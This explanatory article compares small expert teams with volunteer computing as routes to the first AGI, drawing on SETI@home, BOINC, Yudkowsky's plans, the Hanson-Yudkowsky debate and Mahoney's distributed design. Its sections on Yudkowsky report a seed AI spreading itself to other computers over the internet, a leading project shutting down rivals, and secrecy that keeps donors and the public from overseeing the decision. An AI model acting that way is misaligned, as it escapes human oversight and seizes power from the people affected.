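# Who would build the first artificial general intelligence, and where it would run: a small expert team or volunteers' home computers

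## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. Since the late 1990s, people who expect such a system have argued about who will build the first one and what it will run on. Some have expected it to come from a small group of exceptional researchers, perhaps sharing one good computer. Others have expected a program spread over the home computers of thousands or millions of volunteers. A third answer is a large organisation with a very large budget, which describes the companies that lead the field in 2026.

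The original question, which offers a choice between a small expert team and volunteers' home computers, combines two largely independent questions. These are who designs the system (picks the method and writes the code) and whose machines run it. For example, five people can design a system that runs on a million borrowed home computers, and a thousand open-source contributors can write a program that runs on one laptop. Three kinds of designer and three kinds of machine make nine combinations. Each has a real example, though most of the examples are far from general intelligence.

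| Who designs it | One computer | A data centre | Volunteers' homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few experts | AlexNet (2012), an image-recognition program that three researchers trained on one machine with two graphics cards | Midjourney's image generator (2022), the work of about a dozen people on rented cloud machines | SETI@home (1999), a Berkeley team's search for alien radio signals |
| A large organisation | Google's Gemma, a model small enough to answer questions on a laptop, though Google trained it in data centres | GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI's flagship model | IBM's World Community Grid (2004), a platform for scientific calculations |
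| An open crowd | Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers write and anyone can run at home | BLOOM (2022), a language model that about a thousand researchers built on a French public supercomputer | Leela Chess Zero (2018), a chess program that learned from games its volunteers' machines played |

The right-hand column causes confusion because "distributed" sounds like "open", but a distributed project need not be open. Alexander (2004), in *IBM's World Community Grid*, pointed out that only IBM's programmers could see the code of the company's volunteer platform, and that IBM alone decided which research projects could use it. People who lent their computers to it had no say in the design. An argument for openness is therefore not by itself an argument for home computers, or vice versa.

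### Volunteer computing

Volunteer computing means splitting a large calculation into pieces and running them on computers whose owners donate the machines' spare time. It became famous through SETI@home, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in May 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for signals of artificial origin. Volunteers installed a program that fetched a piece of the recordings over the internet, analysed it and sent back the results. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), the team's own account, puts the peak at about one million active participants. Press coverage lasted about a year, and after that the number of participants slowly fell.

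The pieces, called work units, each held 107 seconds of signal from 1/256 of the radio band that the team recorded. In the early format, a work unit was roughly a quarter of a megabyte, which a dial-up modem could download in about a minute. Analyzing it took a lot of computation. The signal from a transmitter on a moving planet would drift up or down in frequency at an unknown rate, so the program tried as many as 123,000 different drift rates. On Windows machines, the version that ran without a graphics card took a median of about two and a quarter hours per work unit. The program then sent Berkeley a list of at most 30 detections.

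Cutting up a recording can split a signal between two pieces, so the team overlapped neighbouring work units by about 20 seconds. A source usually took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so at least one work unit would contain the whole crossing. Some of the data had to be sent twice, but no home computer needed data from another.

The results also had to be checked. Overheated processors made errors, some versions of the program had bugs, and a few volunteers faked results to collect credit for work their machines had not done. So the server sent each work unit to two computers and accepted the answer only if their results agreed within a small tolerance, which was needed because different processors round decimals differently. If the results disagreed, the server sent the work unit to a third computer, and so on until there was a consensus. Checking everything twice used half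 of the project's computing power. Korpela and colleagues report that the team later let computers with a run of correct results skip most checks, which reduced that share to a few percent.

SETI@home's first software did one job, and volunteers had to install a new version whenever the scientists changed the analysis. In 2002 a Berkeley team under David Anderson, one of the project's scientists, began work on a general replacement called the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing (BOINC). Any research group can set up a BOINC server and write its own application, and volunteers install one program and pick which projects to support. The first BOINC project started in 2004, and SETI@home switched to BOINC the following year. In his 2019 paper *BOINC*, Anderson counted about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices, not including Folding@home, the protein-simulation project that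 Stanford researchers had set up separately.

Anderson says the platform suits large batches of jobs where the number finished per day matters more than how soon any particular one finishes. It is poor for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or move a lot of data for each unit of computing. This is because the machines belong to strangers, differ from one another, and go offline without notice when somebody shuts a laptop or loses interest. None of this does much harm when the work units are independent. If one comes back a week late, nothing else was waiting for it, and if it never comes back, the server can send it to someone else.

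A weather simulation split by region would be harder to run on volunteers' computers. Air flows from each region into the next, so each computer would need its neighbours' latest results before it could calculate the next step, and one sleeping laptop would stall the whole simulation. Climateprediction.net, a BOINC project, avoids this by giving each volunteer a complete climate simulation with slightly different settings. This works because the scientists wanted thousands of separate simulations, but it would not help someone who wanted a single simulation too big for any home computer.

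### Why people asked it around 2000

At the turn of the century, home computers were an attractive source of computing power. Alexander recalled that scientists struggled to get time on large machines while millions of idle PCs ran flying-toaster screensavers. *HEP@Home*, a 2004 paper on a BOINC-based system, put SETI@home's speed at 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 12 trillion for one large conventional supercomputer. It also cited a projection that 150 million PCs would be online by 2015.

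The scientists got the machines almost free, because volunteers bought them and paid for the electricity. Anderson later estimated that a typical large BOINC project cost its research group about $100,000 a year to run, and that renting the same computing from Amazon would have cost $42 million.

For the few people openly trying to build human-level AI, volunteer computing looked like a way around their main handicap, a lack of money. Nobody was then spending billions of dollars on the problem, and they could not afford a supercomputer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, published his plan for a small-team project in 2000, one year after SETI@home started. The computers running SETI@home's screensaver were together faster than a national laboratory's best machine, and anyone thinking about a project like Yudkowsky's could wonder whether an AI might run the same way.

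But the comparison of sixty trillion to twelve trillion overstated the home computers' advantage, because it counted only arithmetic. The processors in a supercomputer sit in one room and constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links, while SETI@home's machines exchanged nothing with each other. Volunteers had beaten the supercomputer at jobs that can be split into independent pieces. Nobody could say in 2000 whether AI was such a job, because nobody knew what the program would look like.

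### Training, inference and the units of computing

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which makes the question much more definite. A neural network is in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A fairly small language model has 7 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, which just about fits in the memory of a decent home computer.

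Training is the long calculation that sets the parameters, from data or from trial and error. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. When Anderson wrote, he put the peak speed of the home computers on sale at over 3 trillion FLOP/s, including the graphics chip. Someone doing one sum every five seconds on a pocket calculator would need nearly half a million years to match one second of computing at that speed.

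By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and inference takes about two. The gap between the two jobs is much larger than this makes it sound, because training runs through so much text:

- Training the 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The home computer above would need some 440 years at its peak speed.
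- A 500-token answer from the finished model takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOP, or between two and three seconds at the same speed.

Real machines fall short of their peak on both jobs, so these are best cases. Korpela and colleagues estimate that SETI@home performed roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP over its lifetime. In theory, that would be enough for about fourteen such training runs.

Volunteers' home computers could train a model together in theory, but bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, makes it impractical. Copying a 14-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and would have taken more than three weeks over a dial-up modem. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so machines training one model together have to keep exchanging their changes. In this respect, training is more like a weather simulation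 than like SETI@home. Inference, which is using the trained model to answer questions, is easier to distribute if the whole model fits on each machine, because one user's question does not depend on another's.

### Whether AGI already exists

Asking who will build the first AGI assumes that nobody has built it yet, but in 2026 some prominent people think somebody has. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "for me personally, I do think we're there". If he is right, a large organisation built the first AGI. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

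ARC Prize is an organisation that publishes tests of how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, players have to work out the rules and goals of simple games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. With those features it also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Even so, ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

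Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the parts still missing.

The argument resumed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs. Elon Musk took this as proof that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no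 fully self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, as NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The two men mostly agreed about what the machines can do but disagreed about how much weight to give a proof compared with learning to drive, and no definition of AGI in use settles that.

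## The case for a small expert team

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind twice in about two years about how to build the first AGI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a person and improves its own design until it surpasses people. This would bring about the "Singularity", his word for the creation of an intelligence greater than any person's. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He expected nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, to produce weapons that could kill everyone, and he thought a smarter mind had to arrive first.

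### Yudkowsky's three plans

In an early draft, Yudkowsky planned to run the finished AI on computers all over the internet. He dropped this before publishing, mainly for political reasons. He expected part of the public, and perhaps governments, to oppose the project, and running the AI over the internet would have exposed it to public view and given regulators a tempting target. He also decided that too many things could go wrong. He preferred plans that needed only about half of what people could do at their best, so that a setback would delay the project without ending it. Neither reason was technical, and he still suggested promoting encryption on the internet in case the project needed distributed computing.

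Yudkowsky still wanted volunteers, but now as programmers instead of as owners of computers. He announced the plan on 1 January in a mailing-list post, *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), and summed it up there as using open-source development to start an AI industry. Anyone may read, use and improve open-source code. In the plan, he argued that a mind was too complex for "any one project with a realistic level of funding". He expected a team working alone to spend its money writing and debugging basic tools. Each good new idea would add to a closed project's expenses, but would attract more programmers to an open one. He thought he could have one paid developer and a thousand volunteers, which he preferred to the ten paid developers that a company with investors would end up with.

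Businesses would then adopt the volunteers' framework because it made software cheaper to write, and they would contribute their improvements to it. Only the last stage, a full seed AI that he named Elisson, might need a centralised effort. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would coordinate the project. Yudkowsky guessed that it needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. With a couple of dozen staff and unlimited time, it could probably reach the Singularity. He badly wanted to get there faster, which more money would make possible.

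After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note at the top of the document that withdrew most of this. The institute no longer planned to work in the open, an AI industry might be unnecessary, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better, and that building one might therefore take fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem turned out to be harder, the open-source plan would be the fallback.

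So his choice between a crowd of programmers and a small team depended only on his estimate of how much work it would take to build a mind. He lowered that estimate because he had revised a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, not because a program had worked. When he wrote the plan, the framework was only an idea, and its programming language had no finished design.

The plan also covers the computer. Suppose the team's prototype rewrote itself with real creativity but ran up against the limits of the machines it was on. Yudkowsky saw three possibilities:

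- The institute's basement already holds enough hardware, and there is no problem.
- Enough hardware exists for rent, at a couple of million dollars for a few days. The team rents it, quietly.
- No adequate machine exists. The team tries the best one available, fails, goes back to research and tries again when a much better supercomputer comes along.

If the team can use a machine in the basement or a rented one, research is the hard part, and one rich donor could pay for the computer. If no adequate machine exists, the date depends on the chip industry, and the team loses much of its advantage because a richer rival can buy the better machine as soon as it appears. Yudkowsky budgeted for only days of rental because he pictured people writing most of the mind by hand, and the machine then running and improving it. He did not budget for anything like the training of a modern neural network.

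### A few deep ideas

The usual argument for a small team is that the missing ingredient is insight, and that hiring more people does not produce more of it. Yudkowsky wrote that fundamental breakthroughs take either genius or a lucky experiment, and that creating a mind would take more genius than any single breakthrough in history. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". If that is roughly right, a team that already has the right five people would lose little by not hiring hundreds more.

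John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video games Doom and Quake, said in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that one person could conceivably write the code for AGI. He said the code would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, far shorter than that of a web browser or an operating system. He expected the missing ideas to be a handful, each simple enough to fit on the back of an envelope.

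Carmack and Yudkowsky both favour small groups, but they have nearly opposite views of the work. Yudkowsky expected a great deal of original design, and he rejected the idea that a mind is a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in areas from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt at a whole mind. He concluded from Lenat's papers that the main talent required was the willingness to write every feature the program needed, however much work that took. This is closer to stamina than to genius, and a larger staff has more of it. Carmack's view of the work supports a tiny team much more directly.

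Short code can still need an enormous computer. A program of a few thousand lines can train a model with billions of parameters, if it uses software libraries that other people have written. Carmack's claim is about who could design an AGI, and it could be true even if only a very rich organisation could afford to run the program.

The evidence that only a few ideas are missing comes mostly from biology. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky pointed out to the economist Robin Hanson that people and chimpanzees have very similar brains. The human brain has only about four times the volume, yet people are vastly more capable. A small change in design and size seems to have had a very large effect. More recently, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued along similar lines that one fairly simple learning method may underlie human intelligence.

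Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, added that evolution produced the human brain without foresight, by random mutation and selection, so the task cannot demand great sophistication in principle. But he also gave a naive estimate that the search took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. A reader could take the same history as evidence that brute force can succeed without cleverness. The 2000 plan even includes a brute-force scheme. If nanotechnology came first and made computers enormously faster, a crude seed AI might make up for its stupidity by searching more widely, much as the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining, on Yudkowsky's figures, a billion times as many moves.

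For a small team to get there first, the missing ideas must therefore be both few and hard to find by trying thousands of things at once. Otherwise a large laboratory will find them by persistence. The team must also be able to test its ideas on machines it can afford, because a correct idea that gives better results only on a giant computer can't be told from a wrong one until somebody pays for the computer.

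### One coherent design

Some kinds of work are hard to divide among many people. In the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the idea that general AI mostly fails to work until all its parts are in place and then improves abruptly, as happened between chimpanzees and humans. He noted that Peter Cheeseman, another AI researcher, seemed to have reached the same idea independently. If the idea is right, contributors who each improve one part can't tell whether they have helped, a company has nothing to sell along the way, and someone has to keep the whole design in mind for years while the system does very little.

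The demand is stricter for a seed AI, because it has to understand its own program. In the plan, Yudkowsky wanted the team to explain every level of Elisson in terms the AI could use, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture. A program pieced together by people with different theories would be harder to explain. He expected open-source contributors to disagree severely about how minds should work. He saw that the institute could not simply overrule them, since anyone who disliked a decision could copy the code and start a rival version.

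Linux is the obvious counterexample, and the plan mentions it. A Finnish student started the operating system in his spare time, and programmers around the world went on to build it. A few people can keep a design coherent while a crowd supplies most of the labour, provided the design has clean boundaries between its parts. Yudkowsky's open-source plan relied on this division of labour. A small group would define the AI's core, and volunteers would write modules for chess, cash flow or vision that plugged into it.

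Coherence by itself therefore only requires that a few people have the final say. The case for a small team also depends on a mind not splitting into modules, so that work on it would resemble the weather simulation split by region, with everybody waiting for their neighbours. When he wrote the plan, Yudkowsky assumed that a mind did split, at least in its early stages. In his note he gives no reason to think otherwise and says only that the job looked smaller.

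### Secrecy and care

A small group has fewer people who can leak information. Yudkowsky valued this from the start, which is why he wanted to rent the supercomputer quietly. In 2000 he feared interference more than error. He described a nightmare scenario in which the seed AI is ready, but the institute's board, made up of donors who had liked the idea in the abstract, loses its nerve or insists on unworkable rules. He wanted whoever understood the AI best to make the decision. He ruled out a vote, even one by the whole planet, because he considered these engineering questions.

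A private team leaves everyone outside it with no say over a machine that, by Yudkowsky's own account, would decide their future. When the project was still open, it had a partial safeguard that a private team with private code gives up. Yudkowsky thought secrecy usually helped only the people keeping the secret, and he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and even its salaries. If the board went wrong, the staff could have left with the code and founded another institute.

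By 2013 Yudkowsky's emphasis had shifted to building AI carefully. He now wanted "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals remain good for people as it grows more powerful, and he thought that getting the goals almost right would not be enough. To be sure the goals stay good, a team might make the AI prove that each change to itself preserves them before making it. Yudkowsky conceded that this would delay the AI's self-improvement and put a careful project at a significant disadvantage against less careful ones, even if the careful project had more hardware or better researchers.

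A careful team needs a large enough lead over its rivals to have time to be careful. Being small doesn't give it that lead, though it may help the team keep its work secret. Secrecy is useful only if it hurts rivals, who lose information, more than it hurts the team, which loses advice and recruits. But these arguments are mostly reasons to want a small, responsible group to be first, and someone could accept them all and still expect a large, hasty group to win.

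### A small lead that grows

Yudkowsky's most important argument is that a seed AI would turn a slight advantage into an overwhelming one. In *Singularity Analysis*, a companion page to the plan, he predicted that the AI would probably get stuck at the stage of understanding its own architecture, but that once it got past this point "it will go all the way". It could then design new abilities for itself and spread to other computers across the internet, so a project that began on a few machines might end up on a great many without recruiting volunteers.

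The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then build a better one, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reduced the question to the return on reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking ability an AI gains for the next round of self-improvement when it puts a given amount of thought into the current one.

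He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use the letter *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When *k* is below one the reaction dies away, and when it is above one the reaction grows. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Had all of them come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed depends on the length of each cycle as well as on the return. Yudkowsky said he meant this as a simple example and not as evidence about AI, and he sketched three possibilities:

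- **The return is well below one.** Suppose gains grow only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gains about 6.908 units. If it adds those to the 1,000 and tries again, it gains about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **The return is slightly above one.** This is how the world economy has behaved for a long time. AIs speed up growth, but any one of them is a tiny part of the total, so no single project pulls away.
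- **The return is far above one and the cycles are short.** The first AI to reach this point rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

The speed of growth matters so much to a small team because it determines how far ahead a short lead puts it. If two projects are on the same growth curve, one a week behind the other, the leader is about 1% more capable when ability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable when it doubles every day. Yudkowsky imagined a seven-day lead growing so large that the leader could shut down its competitors.

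If whoever leads when self-improvement takes off will win, the winner could as easily be a government or a company with a hundred thousand processors as a small team. To lead at that moment, a small team needs one of the other advantages, most plausibly an idea that nobody else has.

It also matters how good the AI has to be before it can take over the work. Yudkowsky's lower limit was something a little better than a compiler, a program that translates and optimizes other programs. His upper limit was the equivalent of many copies of the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking very fast. His best guess was somewhere in between, though he admitted that it rested mostly on ignorance. A low threshold would suit a small team, which could hand over to the machine early. If the AI is no help until it can do computer science about as well as people, then people have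 to make every improvement up to that point, and a large staff is a big advantage.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in November and December 2008, and again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would be momentous, and had earlier calculated that it could make the world economy double in a matter of months. But he doubted that the growth would happen inside one project.

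Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps every improvement to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He then described a real case that came close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had a head start of many years on the most powerful technology of the century, and a plan to extend it. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

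Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, and doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use them. If intelligence is like that, a small team with the central idea still lacks most of what it needs, and the quickest way to get the rest is to trade with everybody else.

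Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped his team build better tools, such as a better text editor, but did not improve the team's brains. He argued more generally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that farming, science and computers all sped up progress without enlarging anyone's brain or making anyone's neurons run faster. An AI could do the equivalent of both to itself, then use the improved version to look for the next improvement. Hanson was not persuaded that this gave an AI a greater compounding advantage than a team of people with good tools.

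Hanson also listed conditions that make one competitor more likely to dominate the rest, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when past wins make the next win easier. Dominance is less likely when competitors buy from each other, share technical standards or find out what the others are doing. He thought the gaps between competitors were shrinking over history. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality, which he argued was mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that a leader is more likely to pull far ahead when a project's output quickly becomes its own input, and when the competitors' designs differ greatly, since it is hard to copy from a system built on other principles.

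Later in the exchange, Hanson suggested that AIs might buy and sell parts of minds. A project with an excellent vision system could sell it to one with excellent planning, and both would do better than a project that tried to make everything itself. Yudkowsky replied that this treated an AI as a person who happened to be easy to copy, and left out what happens when a mind expands onto more hardware and redesigns itself. He expected those changes to raise ability much more steeply than running faster or in greater numbers. Hanson thought his picture already included them, since a bigger or better-designed mind was a mind with improved parts, and economists had plenty of models of product improvement. They disagreed about how easy the parts were to improve and how much difference a better part would make.

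They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson relied on growth models that thousands of specialists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky objected that the models had been tested only on human economies, and he did not trust the results to apply to other kinds of minds. Neither could show that the other was wrong, because there was no self-improving AI to study.

### What keeps a lead in one place

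Five years later, Yudkowsky restated Hanson's objection as a puzzle about countries. If knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should pull further and further ahead. It doesn't, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, since China could import cheaply what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did leave the chimpanzees behind, and he put this down to genes. A useful mutation in one species had no way of reaching the other. So whether one AI project can outrun the world depends on whether the projects are more like countries or more like species. He described the two extremes:

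| | One project pulls away | Many projects advance together |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So different that AIs can hardly share anything they have learned | Similar enough to trade code and skills |
| Research | The leaders keep it secret | Selling a discovery pays better than hoarding it |
| Number of serious projects | Few | Very many |
| Main source of improvement | The AI's changes to itself | Published research and the whole economy of AIs |
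| Effect of adding hardware | One AI grows and still acts as a unit | A large AI breaks up into parts with their own goals |
| Followers | Fall further behind | Catch up cheaply |

These conditions need not go together. A few secretive projects could have very similar designs, so that one stolen file would let a trailing project catch up. But Yudkowsky thought that a high enough return on self-improvement would outweigh all the other conditions. He gave the deliberately absurd example of a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in that time, however many competitors there were and however freely they shared.

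Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner, mainly because he expected the return to be very large. A weaker reason was that approaches to AI at the time varied so much that projects found it hard to borrow from one another. But he agreed that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by making it easy to share improvements, and he respected Hanson's argument that successful methods would drive out the others and make AI systems more alike. He now regarded a world of many AIs improving together as "not completely unthinkable".

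He also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to affect it. A responsible project could perhaps gain enough of an advantage in funding, computers and researchers to stay ahead, even if many projects would otherwise have advanced together. He wrote in a footnote that the priority should be to give this project the smartest researchers if better algorithms matter more than better hardware, and the most computing power if hardware matters more. The case for a small team is much weaker if hardware matters more.

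## The case for volunteers' computers, and the projects that tried

If hardware matters most, a project with no money needs other people's machines, and the public owns many of them. People had this idea before SETI@home launched. In November 1998 Mike Linksvayer told a mailing list that a distributed AI would be one of the neatest things to do with distributed computing (quoted in Bates 1998). He had been thinking about it since he read *True Names*, a novella by Vernor Vinge. In the story, as he recalled it, a distributed AI is called the Mailman because it answers questions slowly, as if by post.

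Supporters of using volunteers' computers argue that a project can use idle machines almost for free, as SETI@home did. The project needs only a server and a program that people are willing to install. It does not need a funder who believes in AGI, so it is not at risk of a funder losing interest or taking it over.

They also argue that the necessary knowledge is already spread among people. A laboratory can hire experts in a few subjects, but most gardeners, plumbers and tax lawyers will always work outside it. Each group of AI researchers also has only part of what a mind would need. In *Distributing a Mind on the Internet*, Humphrys (2001) proposed that researchers put their programs online as servers, so that strangers could use one person's artificial mind as part of a larger one.

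*P2P AGI*, a wiki entry from the P2P Foundation, which promotes peer-to-peer networks, calls it dystopian for one organisation to create and control an AGI, particularly if that organisation is a corporation. The entry nevertheless accepts that one organisation will probably lead the work, and asks for substantial democratic input from the public.

Borrowing home computers doesn't by itself draw on the public's knowledge or keep control out of a single owner's hands. Both aims require volunteers to contribute more than computing power.

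### Donated computing and donated programming

Some volunteers write code instead of lending their computers. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in his 2008 paper *Open Source AI* that publishing an AI's design would discourage corruption, let many people search it for errors and encourage political cooperation. An open-source AI could have all these benefits while running in a single data centre.

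OpenCog, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, was an open-source project to build an AGI. Anyone could contribute code, but the program did not run on a network of volunteers' machines. In July 2011, one of its developers explained that making the software work well across many computers could be a "mammoth task", and that he would rather start again than convert the existing code (Pitt, 2011). He also saw less need than before to spread the program's memory over several machines, because a server with 12 gigabytes of memory had become easy to get.

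Goertzel replied that the project had neither the money nor the volunteer programmers for a rewrite. He thought the main obstacle to AGI was getting OpenCog's various learning methods to work together, and that the team could probably do this on single powerful machines or small networks. According to another message in the thread, nobody would know how to design a distributed version until a single-machine version behaved at least somewhat intelligently. So OpenCog, one of the best-known open projects, had the same priorities as a small expert team and wanted to find the right design before dealing with the number of computers.

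### Mahoney's network of specialists

Matt Mahoney, a programmer who specialises in data compression, wanted to begin with the network. His 2008 paper, *A Proposed Design for Distributed Artificial General Intelligence*, grew out of his 1998 master's thesis, in which he concluded that an index, such as a search engine's, could work efficiently when spread across a network instead of on one giant server. In 2011 he explained and defended the design on several AI mailing lists.

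The network consists of peers, which are programs that run on their owners' computers and send messages directly to each other. Each peer specialises in one subject. No peer has to be generally intelligent, because the generality is supposed to come from having a peer for every subject and a good way of finding the right one. The messages are in ordinary language, so both people and programs can read them. Each has a timestamp and a digital signature that shows who wrote it. Mahoney called his rules for passing on messages competitive message routing (CMR).

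He suggested starting with an application called Mailpool, which would look like an email program without a "to" box. Users would write about anything to nobody in particular, and the network would deliver the message to whoever cared, human or machine. Suppose a woman asks why the lower leaves of her tomato plants have brown spots with rings in them:

1. The peer on her computer signs and timestamps the question. It compares the words with old messages from its neighbours, finds that one neighbour often sends posts about vegetables, and forwards the question there.
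2. The vegetable peer has no answer. But it has a record of another peer that writes about plant diseases, so it passes the question on. If a second copy arrives by a different route, it throws that copy away.
3. The plant-disease peer finds a match with early blight, a fungal disease, and sends back an answer, which is another signed message. This peer can ignore every other subject, which is why Mahoney thought each expert could run on a single computer.
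4. Several replies reach the woman's peer, one of them an advertisement for fungicide. Her peer ranks them by relevance and by the reputation of the senders. A source she already trusts vouches for the plant-disease peer, so its answer goes to the top.

Messages could spread through the network even without clever routing. If every peer that receives a message sends copies to two others at random, the number of peers that have it roughly doubles at each step, so it can cross a network of a million peers in about twenty steps. If each peer forwards a message only once, about a fifth of the network never receives it, so some peers would have to send it again. But with random forwarding, nearly every message passes through nearly every computer, and no home machine could handle the traffic of a large network. Mahoney therefore expected peers to specialise as the network grew, and to learn each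 other's specialities from the messages they had kept.

The hard part is deciding which messages belong together. Mahoney reduced this to estimating their mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one message from another. A compression program can measure this roughly, because it saves space by exploiting patterns, including those the messages share. If two messages compress to 400 and 300 bytes separately but only 600 together, they share about 100 bytes of information. A question about spotted leaves should share more with an article on blight than with one on car insurance.

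Abram Demski, an AI researcher who discussed the plan with Mahoney, objected that similarity is a poor guide to what somebody wants. If he posted an essay, he would be interested in getting back a few similar ones, but if he got back hundreds, he would rather hear from the experts. Mahoney agreed that this was a good point. A computer can store hundreds of similar messages in little space by compressing them, but a person has to read them at full length. He relied on reputation to pick out the experts. If you trust X, and X says that Y is reliable, you have some reason to trust Y.

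Owners can also make money from reputation. An owner whose peer gives useful answers and forwards messages sensibly gains a good name, and can then charge others for a higher place in the peer's rankings. This gives owners a reason to take part without a salary or a grant. But it also tempts them to sell some of the trust they have earned, and only the fear of losing the rest would stop them.

Demski also asked whether large companies would end up running the important parts of such a network. Mahoney admitted that they would keep the advantage of a high reputation. But a search company can now shut out smaller rivals by storing a copy of most of the web and updating it quickly, and it would lose that advantage on his network because everyone would have access to the same messages. There would be several routes to each expert, so nobody could cut people off by controlling a few peers. There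 would also be no general way to delete a message, even if it was a dangerous falsehood, though this would protect unpopular truths as well.

Mahoney thought any good programmer could probably write the software for Mailpool, but he doubted that many people in the world could make its peers intelligent, which the design also required. He left the choice of method to the market, and it might be OpenCog, text compression or something else. The design is therefore a plan for connecting working AIs that somebody still has to build.

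### What it would cost

In the 2011 discussion, Mahoney said that even Bill Gates would not have enough money to build an AGI. He expected the work to take decades of global effort, since it meant making machines do what the world then paid people about $60 trillion a year to do. He proposed paying only for the beginning. He pointed out that one person had designed the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the basic standards of the web, in six weeks, and that millions of others then built the web at their own expense.

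Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion. That is about seventeen years of the world's pay at his earlier figure, or roughly $140,000 for each person then alive. Most of the money would go towards collecting what people know, which he estimated at a billion bits per person. People can pass on knowledge only as fast as they can speak or type. If English text carries about one bit of information per letter, someone typing five letters a second would need more than six years without a break to type a billion bits.

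This is an estimate for billions of human-level workers who together can do everyone's job. A first AGI that could do the full range of mental work would not need to know every employee's customers and filing system, so it might cost far less. Companies that train language models have also obtained much human knowledge by copying existing text rather than interviewing people. Knowledge that people have never written down would still be expensive to collect, so Mahoney's argument for involving the public still partly holds.

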